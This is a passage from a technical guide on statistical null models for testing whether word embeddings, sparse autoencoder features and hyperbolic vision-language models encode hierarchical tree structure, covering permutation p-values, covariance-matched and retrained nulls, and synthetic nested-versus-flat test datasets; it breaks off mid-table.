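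*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this mistake is most serious when there are many tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of 0 even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove these false positives. The Hyperbolicity Atlas contains 818,904 measurements of δ. If they were all noise and someone tested each against 1,000 null sets, about 818 would be more extreme than the values from all their null sets.

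With $B$ null sets, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19. *Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2008) gives 19 for a one-sided test and 39 for a two-sided test. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) points out that adding a few more sets can weaken the test. In a one-sided test with 38 sets, the real data still have to beat all of them, which happens by chance only 2.6% of the time. The test can still reject when one null set does as well as the real data if there are 39 sets.

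A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. To measure that when comparing language models, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, scored each similarity against a null built from 200 permutations. The score is the amount by which the similarity exceeds the null's significance threshold, divided by the largest possible excess. For a cophenetic correlation of 0.78 and a threshold of 0.77, the score is only 0.01/0.23, or about 0.04.

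Another common measure is the difference between the real value and the null average, divided by the standard deviation of the null values. Theiler and colleagues used it because it needs fewer null sets. But Schreiber and Schmitz advise against using it to judge significance, because that assumes the null values are normally distributed. Ten null sets also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the null values are normal, a difference of three estimated standard deviations then has a p-value of about 0.02, compared with 0.003 if the standard deviation were known exactly.

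The first step matters because an analyst who tries several statistics will eventually find one that stands out. Three distances, each with or without centring and with or without scaling to unit length, make 12 tests. If the tests were independent and the data had no real structure, at least one would pass at the 5% level 46% of the time. A safe approach is to choose the test on one sample of features and run it on another.

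### Five nulls, from weakest to strongest

A stronger null has more in common with the real data, so a difference from it rules out more explanations:

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and dimensions | Everything else | The vectors are not plain noise |
| Permuted coordinates | The values in each coordinate | Relations between coordinates | The coordinates are not independent |
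| Covariance-matched Gaussian | The average and the variance in every direction | Clusters and any other shape | There is structure beyond the overall spread |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned | Training changed the distances |
| Network retrained on shuffled text | Architecture, training method and word counts | The contexts of words | The contexts changed the distances |

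The isotropic Gaussian, scaled to unit length, gives the random vectors that the previous section worked through by hand.

To permute coordinates, the analyst shuffles each one separately among the points, like shuffling each column of a spreadsheet on its own. The resulting null data can contain squares. For example, if rank and sex each had their own coordinate, the shuffled points would still include all four combinations represented by *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, which form the corners of a square. In real embeddings, such features rarely line up with single coordinates.

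The covariance-matched Gaussian keeps the relations that shuffling breaks. The analyst computes the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the real vectors, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, and generates each null vector as

$$z = \mu + L\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. If the real vectors have unit length, the null vectors need the same scaling. Quigley uses this as his main null because a Gaussian adds the least structure to a given average and covariance. It does not keep each coordinate's exact distribution, however, so it is not stronger than the permuted null in every respect.

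An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one and processes the same text, but its weights are random. It can still produce groups. For example, two occurrences of the same word start from the same vector and may stay close in later layers.

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones requires more than one random initialisation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares small trained and untrained networks by the size of a geometric structure built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional versions. For one architecture, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts, and sizes varied strongly between random seeds. Yang and colleagues used only one initialisation for the random network in their atlas.

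Retraining on shuffled text is the most demanding of the five, because the null network goes through the same training as the real one. It learns how common each word is but almost nothing about which words belong together.

### GloVe and Word2Vec against three nulls

Quigley applied the first three nulls to GloVe and Word2Vec, which both have 300 dimensions. From the 100,000 most frequent words in each, he drew 2,000, with equal numbers from ten frequency bands. He computed Euclidean distances, took the largest δ over 50,000 random quadruples, and repeated the calculation on ten sets from each null. His values are δ/diameter, so relative δ is twice as large:

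| Vectors | δ/diameter, real | δ/diameter, covariance-matched null | Relative δ, real | Relative δ, null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unit length | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Word2Vec, unit length | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GloVe, original lengths | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

When the vectors are scaled to unit length, both sets of words are slightly more tree-like than their nulls, but by no more than two null standard deviations. Gaussian noise with matching covariance has a relative δ of 0.20 to 0.21, which is within the range that Khrulkov and colleagues called strongly hyperbolic.

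The result also depends on the null. These are the differences in null standard deviations, where a negative number means that the real words are more tree-like:

| Null | GloVe, unit length | Word2Vec, unit length | GloVe, original lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | +3.7 | +0.7 | −10 |
| Permuted coordinates | +1.5 | −1.0 | −9.8 |
| Covariance-matched | −1.3 | −2.0 | −5.3 |

Unit-length GloVe appears less tree-like than the first null, which is pure noise. Its uneven variance leaves it with only 124 effective dimensions out of 300, which raises relative δ. The difference disappears when GloVe is compared with the covariance-matched null, which has the same uneven variance.

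When GloVe vectors keep their original lengths, their relative δ is less than half that of the covariance-matched null. Part of the reason is their large diameter, which is 22 null standard deviations above the null average. The words also form something like a star. When Quigley linked each word to its 15 nearest neighbours, one word had links to 1,553 of the other 1,999, while the best-connected point in a null set had 386 on average. He suggests that such hubs are the words closest to the average vector, but he did not check which words they are.

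### Retraining on shuffled Wikipedia text

To find out whether the low value came from the meaning of words, Quigley trained new embeddings on 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using GloVe and word2vec skip-gram. He then shuffled the tokens within blocks of 100 million, wrote them back into lines of the original lengths, and trained both methods again. He did this with three random seeds, which made eight models in total.

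The shuffled versions had these average relative δs:

| Embedding | Real text | Its covariance-matched null | Shuffled text | Its covariance-matched null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, unit length | 0.204 | 0.215 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| GloVe, unit length | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.270 | 0.288 |
| Skip-gram, original lengths | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.141 | 0.166 |
| GloVe, original lengths | 0.160 | 0.207 | 0.098 | 0.150 |

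With original lengths, the embeddings from shuffled text are more tree-like than those from real text. They also fall slightly further below their own null, with a gap that is 122% of the real-text gap for skip-gram and 110% for GloVe. A hierarchy of meanings cannot explain this, because the shuffled text has almost no information about meaning. Word frequency and the training method are enough to produce the low values. They may also explain the low value of the released GloVe embedding, but Quigley could not retrain it to check.

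Other statistics show why a difference from a covariance-matched null is only a first step. One, which estimates the number of dimensions from distances between near neighbours, gave about 26 for the released GloVe and 27 for Word2Vec, but 61 and 71 for their nulls. Both differences exceed 100 null standard deviations. When trained on shuffled text, skip-gram kept only 13% of its difference from the null and GloVe kept none, so most of the difference depends on which words occur together.

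The overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words also exceeded the Gaussian null by 45 and 146 standard deviations. But skip-gram trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of that excess, because a few hub words were neighbours of many others. Embeddings can therefore differ greatly from a Gaussian even when the training text has no meaningful context.

### Looking for a tree above the clusters

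Individual words might be too noisy to show a tree that connects larger groups. Quigley therefore divided 20,000 words into between 50 and 1,000 clusters with k-means, averaged the vectors in each cluster, and tested the averages. If the clusters formed a tree, their relative δ should have been lower than the null's. In the four cases with enough averages for an ordinary covariance-matched null, it was not clearly lower:

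| Embedding | Clusters requested | Averages tested | Relative δ | Difference in null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 800 | 737 | 0.254 | −0.8 |
| GloVe | 1,000 | 851 | 0.216 | −1.8 |
| Word2Vec | 800 | 771 | 0.266 | +1.4 |
| Word2Vec | 1,000 | 909 | 0.238 | −0.4 |

The four tests share data, so they count as fewer than four independent tests. Quigley does not decide whether there is a hierarchy at this level.

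A separate search for unusually dense clusters found groups that bore little resemblance to a taxonomy. In Word2Vec they included first names, surnames, athletes and the cities that appear at the start of news reports. In GloVe they were frequent words and two groups of numbers. Neither embedding had a dense cluster of animals, colours or body parts. Relative δ remained below the null average in every case after removing the dense clusters and drawing new samples, but the gap varied widely, from 0.4 to 4.4 null standard deviations for GloVe.

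Tests inside clusters need a different comparison because many statistics change with the number of points. Quigley compared each cluster with a random subset of the same size. With 100 k-means clusters, the median relative δ was 0.222 inside clusters and 0.206 in the random subsets for GloVe, and 0.212 and 0.184 for Word2Vec. The clusters were therefore less tree-like than the random subsets, perhaps partly because a cluster has a smaller diameter.

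### When a fitted null misleads

A covariance estimated from too few points gives a bad null. If there are no more points than dimensions, the estimate is rank-deficient (it has no variance in some directions), so the null sets are flatter than they should be.

This can make pure noise look tree-like. Suppose an analyst fits a Gaussian to 1,000 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions. The fitted covariance has only about 700 effective dimensions. Distances in the null sets then vary by 1.9%, compared with 1.0% among the random vectors, so the null has nearly twice their relative δ. The random vectors would therefore seem much more tree-like than their null.

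One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with that of an isotropic Gaussian. Quigley used it when he had fewer than 600 cluster averages, but it can shift δ in the opposite direction. On artificial data with no structure, shrinkage made the points look less tree-like than the null by 0.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, enough to hide a real effect.

Even 2,000 points in 300 dimensions leave a small error. In Quigley's own check, the Word2Vec null sets had clearly more uneven variance than the real vectors. This unevenness raises the null's relative δ, by about 5% for Gaussian data of this size and effective dimension. Word2Vec's relative δ was 14% below its null, so this error could account for about a third of the gap.

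Theiler and Prichard describe another problem with fitted nulls in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*. They tested whether numbers were Gaussian by averaging their fourth powers, a statistic that depends heavily on the variance. A sample with a large variance has a large average fourth power, but its null sets also have a large variance because they are drawn from a Gaussian fitted to that sample. The sample's average therefore almost always falls near the middle of the null values. The test almost never rejected Gaussian data, although it was meant to do so 5% of the time, and it also missed many samples that were not Gaussian.

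Their solution is to make every null set match the real one exactly in the chosen properties. For the covariance of a set of vectors, there is a simple way to do this. Put the centred vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$, and compute

$$X' = QX,$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation of the $n$ points that leaves a column of equal numbers unchanged. Each row of $X'$ is a random mixture of the real vectors. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, $X'^\top X' = X^\top X$, so the covariance is exactly the same. If the real vectors are Gaussian, the p-value is exact, even with fewer points than dimensions. Scaling the mixtures to unit length disturbs the match slightly.

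A null can also match the real data too closely, which makes a test less able to find a difference, according to *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series*. For example, if whitening has made all the real distances equal, the distances in the mixtures are equal too, and no test could tell the two sets apart.

The same caution applies to nulls from other fields. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people* uses a control from neuroscience that matches correlations across neurons, time and experimental conditions. In a test for trees, it would be a mistake to match the inner products between feature vectors, because those inner products determine every distance.

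### Ten null sets and one sample of words

With ten null sets, a rank-based p-value cannot fall below 1/11, about 0.09. Quigley instead required a difference of at least three null standard deviations. He warns that values near this threshold are weak evidence because he does not know the exact distribution of the differences.

Results also vary with the choice of words, and null sets do not measure this variation. In one of the GloVe tests, the search for dense clusters found none to remove, so the test on a new sample of 2,000 words was a repeat of the original. The two results differed by three null standard deviations. The original was −1.3, and all GloVe results after the search were between −4.4 and −0.4, so the repeat must have been a little below −4. Only one of the two samples passed the threshold, although both came from the same embedding.

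Results 3 apart suggest that the samples have a standard deviation of about $3/\sqrt{2} = 2.1$. Combining this with the null's standard deviation of 1 gives $\sqrt{1 + 2.1^2} = 2.35$, so a threshold of three standard deviations is about 7. By this stricter threshold, even the −5.3 for GloVe with original lengths is uncertain. The estimate of 2.1 is very rough because it comes from only two samples. Quigley gives a 95% range of 0.95 to 68 for it.

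Relative δ was still below the null average in every test of individual words from real text. Quigley proposes testing at least ten separate samples and pooling the results to find out whether this reflects a weak tree structure. The 100,000 words are enough for 50 non-overlapping samples of 2,000. If each sample were equally likely to fall above or below the null average, all ten would fall below it with probability 1/1,024. But a badly fitted null could also put every sample on the same side, so the analyst should first run the whole procedure on artificial Gaussian data and check that about half the results fall below the null average.

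### Why failing to beat a null does not disprove a hierarchy

Data can differ from a null without having a hierarchy, since flat clusters can also differ from a Gaussian. Failing to find a difference is even less informative. For example, Schreiber and Schmitz tested 128 years of monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index for nonlinear behaviour and found that the real series was no more predictable than 99 artificial ones. Because the climate's governing equations suggest that it is nonlinear, they thought it most likely that a single series of monthly values captured too little of the process.

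A test for trees can miss a real hierarchy if its statistic is insensitive to it. For example, the largest δ over random quadruples is insensitive to weak groups. The test can also miss a hierarchy if the null data keep part of its effect. Nava and Wyart predict that a hierarchy makes word vectors vary most along the axes that separate broad branches. If so, a covariance-matched Gaussian has the same large variances along those axes, and any statistic that depends mainly on these variances will give similar values for the real words and the null.

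Random samples of words, like random quadruples, tend to miss small branches. A sample of 2,000 words out of 100,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least two words from a given family of 16. To test such families, the analyst has to include every word in them. An embedding retrained on shuffled text is then especially useful as a null, because it has vectors for the same words.

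## Checking a tree that training put there

Unlike GloVe and Word2Vec, some newer models have a rule, called a tree prior, that arranges their features in a tree. These features form a tree even if the data have no hierarchy, so the analyst has to separate what the prior guarantees from what the data contributed.

### How a tree prior enters

Tree priors are older than SAEs. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Jenatton and colleagues studied sparse coding with a penalty that makes the active dictionary directions follow a hierarchy.

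Some recent SAEs use a gate that switches a child feature off whenever its parent is inactive. Matryoshka SAEs instead use nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest dictionary has few features, so it tends to learn general concepts, and the features added by the larger dictionaries supply detail.

Other models are trained to place general items near the origin of hyperbolic space and specific ones farther out. Each general item has a cone that opens away from the origin, and an entailment loss penalises specific items that fall outside their parent's cone.

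### What Tree SAE guarantees

Tree SAE, the gated design by Cao and colleagues, divides its features into two or four layers. Each feature has one assigned parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an artificial root. If the encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for feature $i$, and $p$ is its parent, the feature's final strength is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

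The gate alone does not ensure that a parent and its child represent related concepts. In one Tree SAE, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Cao and colleagues therefore added a loss that requires the first layer to reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on. They analyse the case of one parent and one child and conclude that this loss keeps the parent related to the child's concept.

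With several children, however, the concepts can still be unrelated to each other. Suppose a parent has three children, for Mondays, butter and elections, whose concept directions are perpendicular, and each input contains exactly one of the three concepts, equally often. The loss is as low as possible if the parent points along the average of the three directions, which gives it a cosine of 0.58 with each. Each child's decoder direction then points along the part of its concept that the parent leaves out, so it is perpendicular to the parent and has a cosine of 0.82 with its own concept. These unrelated concepts therefore look like a family by all these measures.

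Perpendicular directions are also poor evidence because reconstruction training itself pushes parent and child decoder directions toward a right angle, as Cao and colleagues show. The average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary SAE, compared with about 0.029 for random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the language model these SAEs were trained on.

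An analyst could accidentally produce a perfect tree score from the assigned tree by representing each feature as the sum of its own decoder direction and those of its ancestors. This choice seems natural because a child is active only when its ancestors are. If all the directions are perpendicular, the squared distance between two such sums equals the number of edges between the features in the assigned tree. This would be nearly true even for an untrained Tree SAE with random directions and randomly assigned parents. Two pairs of siblings under different parents would then have a quartet score close to 0 and a long inner edge.

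The number of children a parent has is also weak evidence of how many subtypes its concept has. During training, Cao and colleagues move inactive children to parents with a large accumulated loss. If two parents have losses of 90 and 30 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. A parent can therefore have many children just because it is often active or reconstructs poorly.

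Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that siblings represent different cases of the parent concept. But in the sparsest two-layer version, only about 26 first-layer and 6 second-layer features are active per token, so an active parent has at most 0.23 active children on average. Even arbitrary siblings would therefore rarely be active together.

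| Property | Where it comes from in Tree SAE |
|---|---|
| Each feature has one parent | Built in |
| A child is active only with its parent | Built in |
| The parent's direction aligns with the child's concept | Encouraged by the loss |
| Parent and child directions are nearly perpendicular | Encouraged by the loss |
| Siblings are rarely active together | Encouraged by the limit on active features |
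| The child's concept is a special case of the parent's | Free to test |
| Siblings have related meanings | Free to test |

In Cao and colleagues' main test, a pair of features passes if both decoder directions are among the five that align best with a linear classifier's estimate of the child concept's direction. Tree SAEs had more passing pairs than the other designs. This mainly shows that the training loss works as intended, although the result was not guaranteed, since some assigned pairs still failed.

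To test whether the tree's links are meaningful, the analyst can show people a mix of real and shuffled parent-child pairs, without saying which are real, and ask whether each child is a special case of its parent. The shuffled pairs are made by reassigning children among the parents in the same layers, which preserves the shape of the tree.

### How an ordinary SAE shapes its geometry

Even without a tree prior, an SAE's training loss affects how its features are arranged. Suppose a labrador activates a *dog* feature and a perpendicular *labrador* feature, each with strength 1. The classic SAE loss penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with strength 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a *labrador* feature that includes the dog component, an effect called feature absorption.

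Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived a general condition from the optimum of this loss. Take two features whose decoder directions form an angle $\theta$. Let $z_2$ be the strength of the second feature, with a minimum of 0 and a mean of $m$. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ has to lie within the range of

$$\frac{z_2 - m}{m}$$

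on inputs where the first feature is inactive. If the features are independent and sparse, $z_2$ takes both low and high values on those inputs, so the range is wide and any angle is allowed. But if the first feature is *dog* and the second is *labrador*, $z_2$ is always 0 when *dog* is inactive. The only possible value is then −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical.

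An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a strict parent and child as separate features. It can either replace *dog* with separate features for the breeds (feature splitting) or keep *dog* only for dogs that lack a feature of their own (absorption). Both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Grandien and colleagues found that absorption also lowers the quality of the hierarchies in the SAEs they compared.

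Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's activations for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On that text, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs from 3,700 features violated the condition. When he ran the same SAE on French, German or computer code, some pairs did, and these tended to be hierarchical. In French text, for example, a feature for French loanwords was active whenever a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was. So the absence of strict parent–child pairs on the training text does not show that GPT-2 lacks a hierarchy, and their appearance on other text may only reflect the change of data.

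The theory covers ideal solutions with a penalty on activation strength, but many current SAEs instead limit the number of active features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such an SAE can recover both parent and child if its dictionary is large enough, the limit is right, and the data meet certain conditions. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2. Their rule for identifying pairs requires the parent to be active in at least about 70% of the child's cases, so it allows exceptions. It also requires the parent to be active more often than the child, so the pairs can never form a loop, even in unstructured data.

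The size of the SAE can determine whether a parent appears. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that represents words starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 features, the best match was active on 96% of test words starting with "ab". That share fell to 24% with 2,048 features, then rose to 95% with 131,072. The drop disappeared when they allowed as many active features in the smaller SAEs as in the largest.

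Distances between decoder directions changed too. Among features for "a" and two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features but 0.008 in the largest SAE, which also allowed twice as many active features. These features would look like a loose group in the smaller SAE and something close to a star in the larger one. Both SAEs used the same data and embedding model, so a tree score based on decoder directions partly measures the size and sparsity of the SAE.

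### Flat and hierarchical data in simulation

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data whose structure they knew. Each input had 512 dimensions and combined eight true features. In the flat data, these came from a set of 4,096 features with no parents or children. The hierarchical data had 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and each input combined the parent and one randomly chosen child from each of four families.

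They used activation patterns to measure what share of a smaller SAE's features had a match in every larger one. With the correct limit of eight active features, the averages were 93.6% to 96.1% for flat data and 91.9% to 99.1% for hierarchical data, depending on SAE size. Since most features persisted as the dictionary grew even with flat data, their persistence is not evidence of a hierarchy.

These simulations measured recovery, not tree scores, but the same data could calibrate a tree test. A test on decoder distances could not find the families, though, if the SAE recovered the true directions perfectly. Those directions were random in both datasets, even for parents and their children, so the distances between them would be close to those of a star.

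The distance $-\log|\rho|$ between activation patterns would not find the right tree either. If a parent is active on 1% of inputs and each child on half of those, the correlation between parent and child is about 0.71. This gives a distance of 0.35, so the path from one child to the other through the parent has length 0.70. But siblings in these data are never active together, so their correlation is about −0.005 and their distance is 5.3. No tree allows two nodes to be farther apart than the length of a path between them. For mutually exclusive siblings, counting how often a child is active without its parent works better.

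### Retraining on activations without a hierarchy

Quigley's word embeddings trained on shuffled text showed how much structure comes from training alone. The same approach works for SAEs:

1. List what the architecture and the loss guarantee, and choose a tree score that they leave free.
2. Create activations without a hierarchy.
3. Train the same model on the real and the altered activations, with the same size, sparsity and training time.
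4. Repeat both with several random seeds.
5. Compare the tree scores, treating each training run as one observation.
6. Test the real tree on data or distances that the prior did not touch.

The second step is the hardest. Shuffling each coordinate separately would also remove the sparse features that an SAE is supposed to find. An alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the real activations, then shuffle each feature's strengths among the tokens independently. Combining the shuffled strengths with random directions gives new activations in which features keep their frequencies and typical strengths, but no feature depends on another. Also training on data with a planted hierarchy would show whether the score can detect one.

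For the fifth step, three runs on each kind of data are barely enough. If all three real runs score higher than all three null runs, the p-value is 1/20, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. With five runs each, it can be as low as 1/252. Testing thousands of features from a single run is no substitute for more runs, because those features all come from the same training.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies such controls to a network that analyses the sprays of particles from collisions. It trains SAEs on the real network, on an untrained copy, and on activations with each of the 128 coordinates shuffled. The SAEs for the untrained network reconstructed its activations as well as or better than those for the trained network did, leaving 0.6% to 3.7% of the variance unexplained. Good reconstruction therefore did not show that the features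 reflected anything the network had learned.

Features can reappear across seeds even when the activations have been shuffled. Up to 32% did so, because shuffling makes the individual coordinates easy for an SAE to find repeatedly. An artificial tree could also reappear, so the analyst has to compare a tree's score with the null as well as across seeds.

A simple check for a gated SAE is to switch off the gate after training and count how often the child feature would be active without its parent. A low rate suggests that the containment comes from the data, but a high rate is harder to interpret because training never corrected the child's encoder on inputs where the gate was closed.

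### An audit of hyperbolic vision-language models

In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) checked whether hyperbolic models of images and text contain the hierarchy that their training aims for. They examined seven released models from three families (MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP), as well as versions they retrained themselves.

The audit first measured how strongly the embeddings use hyperbolic space, which depends on $u = \sqrt{c}\,\rho$, where $c$ is the strength of the curvature and $\rho$ is the length of the embedding. The largest value of $u$ was 0.37, at which hyperbolic geometry stretches distances by only 2.2%. The stretch would reach 10% at about 0.84. The models therefore gain almost none of hyperbolic space's advantage for fitting trees.

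A model can also reduce the entailment loss by lowering the curvature, without changing the order of the items. This makes $u$ smaller and the cones wider, so more items fall inside them. With the models' usual settings, the angle between a cone's axis and its edge is $\arcsin(0.2/u)$, which is about 42° at $u = 0.30$ and reaches 90° once $u$ falls to 0.2. In the trained models, this angle was at or near 90° for text embeddings. In Kim and colleagues' retrained HyCoCLIP models with standard settings, at most 0.4% of images fell outside their caption's cone, but cones this wide nearly guarantee such a low rate.

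Kim and colleagues ran a test that was not part of the training loss, using CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes in 20 larger groups. They paired each class with its group and measured the percentage of pairs in which the class, the more specific concept, had the longer embedding. Longer text prompts might also have longer embeddings, so they compared this percentage with 10,000 random pairings of the same classes and groups.

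None of the released models had a detectable excess. The largest difference, about 5 percentage points in a PHyCLIP model, was in the wrong direction. Among the retrained models, one small PHyCLIP scored 9.5 points above its null (2.7 null standard deviations), but only in a single run. Kim and colleagues trained the larger versions with three seeds, and no positive result appeared in all three. One version of ordinary CLIP, which has no hyperbolic loss, also passed the detection threshold of 1.6 null standard deviations.

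Kim and colleagues then added artificial effects of known size to find out what the test could detect. It detected a 13.5-point excess in 80% of trials, so it could easily miss a 5-point excess. It also cannot detect a hierarchy that depends only on level. If every specific concept were longer than every general one, the real pairs and the random pairings would all score 100%, so the excess would be zero.

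A separate test compared general and specific concepts within each of the 20 groups, adjusting for prompt length and shuffling the labels "general" and "specific" instead of the pairings. The base-size MERU model, MERU-B, had a small median difference of +0.0147 in the expected direction (p = 0.0003 after correction for multiple tests). The corresponding HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP models showed no detectable difference (p = 0.61 and 0.22). MERU-B therefore contains some information about how general a concept is. It is unresolved whether this adds anything to the angles between embeddings, because the test for that had at most a 28% chance of detecting even a very large effect.

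Captions gave a clearer result. Kim and colleagues compared captions of whole images with captions of regions within them, expecting the more specific whole-image captions to have longer embeddings. In the released base-size models, real pairs followed this order more often than shuffled ones, by 4.7 to 6.4 null standard deviations. Ordinary CLIP showed the reverse. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were trained on region captions, but MERU was not, so that training cannot explain the whole effect. However, length added little information beyond the angle, explaining at most 0.23 percentage points more of the variation in which captions belonged together.

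### SAE families against randomised siblings

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested decoder directions against groups of unrelated words. Their starting point is a calculation of when a dictionary should replace children with their parent. Suppose $k$ children are active, and each child's vector is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, representing all the children exactly costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is therefore cheaper when

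$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold for switching to the parent falls as more children are active, from $2\alpha^2$ with two to $1.25\alpha^2$ with five. In artificial data, the observed switch came within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings.

Zhang and colleagues then took families from WordNet, such as *fruit* with *apple*, *banana* and *pear*, and examined SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they estimated the threshold from the children's activations, using the number of children in place of $k$. They also measured how much better the decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than they matched the children's own directions. This gap should be larger for families with a lower threshold, so the gap and the threshold should be negatively correlated.

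They chose their statistics on 50 families, then applied them unchanged to new ones. The null replaced each family's children with children from other families and repeated the calculation 500 times. With family size held constant, the new families gave:

| Layer | Shared direction | Families | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Average of the family | 75 | −0.605 | 0.002 |
| 11 | Main axis of variation | 41 | −0.914 | 0.002 |

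Both p-values are the lowest possible with 500 draws. The test against the null could also come out negative. When Zhang and colleagues used the family average in layer 11, the result fell within the range of the random families (p = 0.108).

These statistics replaced the ones they had originally planned. Their preregistered test measured how often a family's words shared the same strongest feature, and required that rate to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold. The correlation was +0.41, and they traced most of it to family size. They developed the new measure afterwards, so the evidence comes from the families they had set aside.

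The random families match the real ones in size, but not jointly in word frequency, decoder length, depth in WordNet or similarity of spelling. The threshold and the gap also come from the same words' activations, which could by itself create some correlation. Random families share this problem, but if they vary less in how tightly their words cluster, their correlations would be weaker for that reason alone. Because Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the SAE on altered activations, their null cannot separate structure in the language model from structure that the SAE added.

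They also added the directions to the model's activations to see how its predictions changed. At layer 6, adding the parent direction made the parent category's name more likely, while random directions had almost no effect. But the child direction had exactly the same median effect as the parent direction. This supports a direction shared by the whole family, but it does not support a hierarchy with the parent above its children, since a flat cluster of related words would also have a shared direction.

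## Telling nested groups from flat clusters and other structures

Flat clusters can also mislead distance tests. Equally tight clusters that are all equally far apart form a valid tree with groups, but no group contains a smaller one. Most tree tests give such data a good score, so a high score cannot show that *animal* splits into *bird* and *fish* and that *bird* splits again.

### Three datasets with a known answer

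Three artificial datasets show which tests can tell the difference. Each has 1,000 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions:

- **Nested groups:** 10 groups, each with 10 subgroups of 10 features. The cosine between two features is 0.5 in the same subgroup, 0.2 in the same group but different subgroups, and 0 otherwise.
- **Flat clusters:** 100 clusters of 10 features. The cosine is 0.5 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.
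- **Random:** 1,000 independent random directions.

To build the nested set, an analyst draws a random unit vector $g$ for each group, $s$ for each subgroup and $u$ for each feature, and computes

$$x = \sqrt{0.2}\,g + \sqrt{0.3}\,s + \sqrt{0.5}\,u,$$

then scales the result to unit length. Because the random vectors are nearly perpendicular, the cosine depends almost entirely on the parts that two features share. Features in the same subgroup share $g$ and $s$, which gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The flat clusters use $\sqrt{0.5}\,s + \sqrt{0.5}\,u$. The actual cosines vary by about 0.02 around the planned values, and the distances by about 0.015.

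A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.000, a cosine of 0.2 to 1.265, and a cosine of 0 to 1.414. Without noise, the nested set is an ultrametric with three different distances. The flat set is also an ultrametric, with two distances, since a point outside a cluster is 1.414 from every point inside it. Both sets therefore have a δ of 0 and a cophenetic correlation of 1.

Adding noise does not make the sets much easier to tell apart. The largest relative δ over 50,000 random quadruples is about 0.07 for all three sets, including the random one. The cophenetic correlation drops to about 0.97 for the nested set and 0.94 for the flat one.

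Even that small difference comes from the number of close pairs, not from nesting. Ten flat clusters of 100 features would have a cophenetic correlation of 0.99, higher than the nested set's. Their average quartet score would be lower, at about 0.29 compared with 0.32, so they would look more tree-like than the nested set on both measures.

Counting the peaks in a histogram of distances is also not enough to tell nested groups from flat clusters. The nested set has three peaks, but so would flat clusters if some had an internal cosine of 0.5 and others 0.2.

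### Drawing four points from four clusters

A better test ignores the distances inside the tight clusters and asks whether the clusters themselves form groups. The analyst draws four features from four different subgroups, with a and b in the same group and c and d in two other groups. Without noise, the sums are:

| | ab + cd | ac + bd | ad + bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested groups | 1.265 + 1.414 = 2.679 | 2.828 | 2.828 |
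| Flat clusters | 2.828 | 2.828 | 2.828 |

Noise changes each sum by about 0.02, much less than the 0.149 gap in the nested set, so the two largest sums stay close together and the third stays well below them. This gives a quartet score of about 0.13. In the flat set, only noise separates the three sums, so the score averages 0.5.

The table compares this test with the others. "Calculated" values follow from the planned distances and group sizes, without noise. "Expected" values are estimates that include noise. In the last three rows, the flat clusters and random features have arbitrary group labels.

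| Test | Basis | Nested | Flat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
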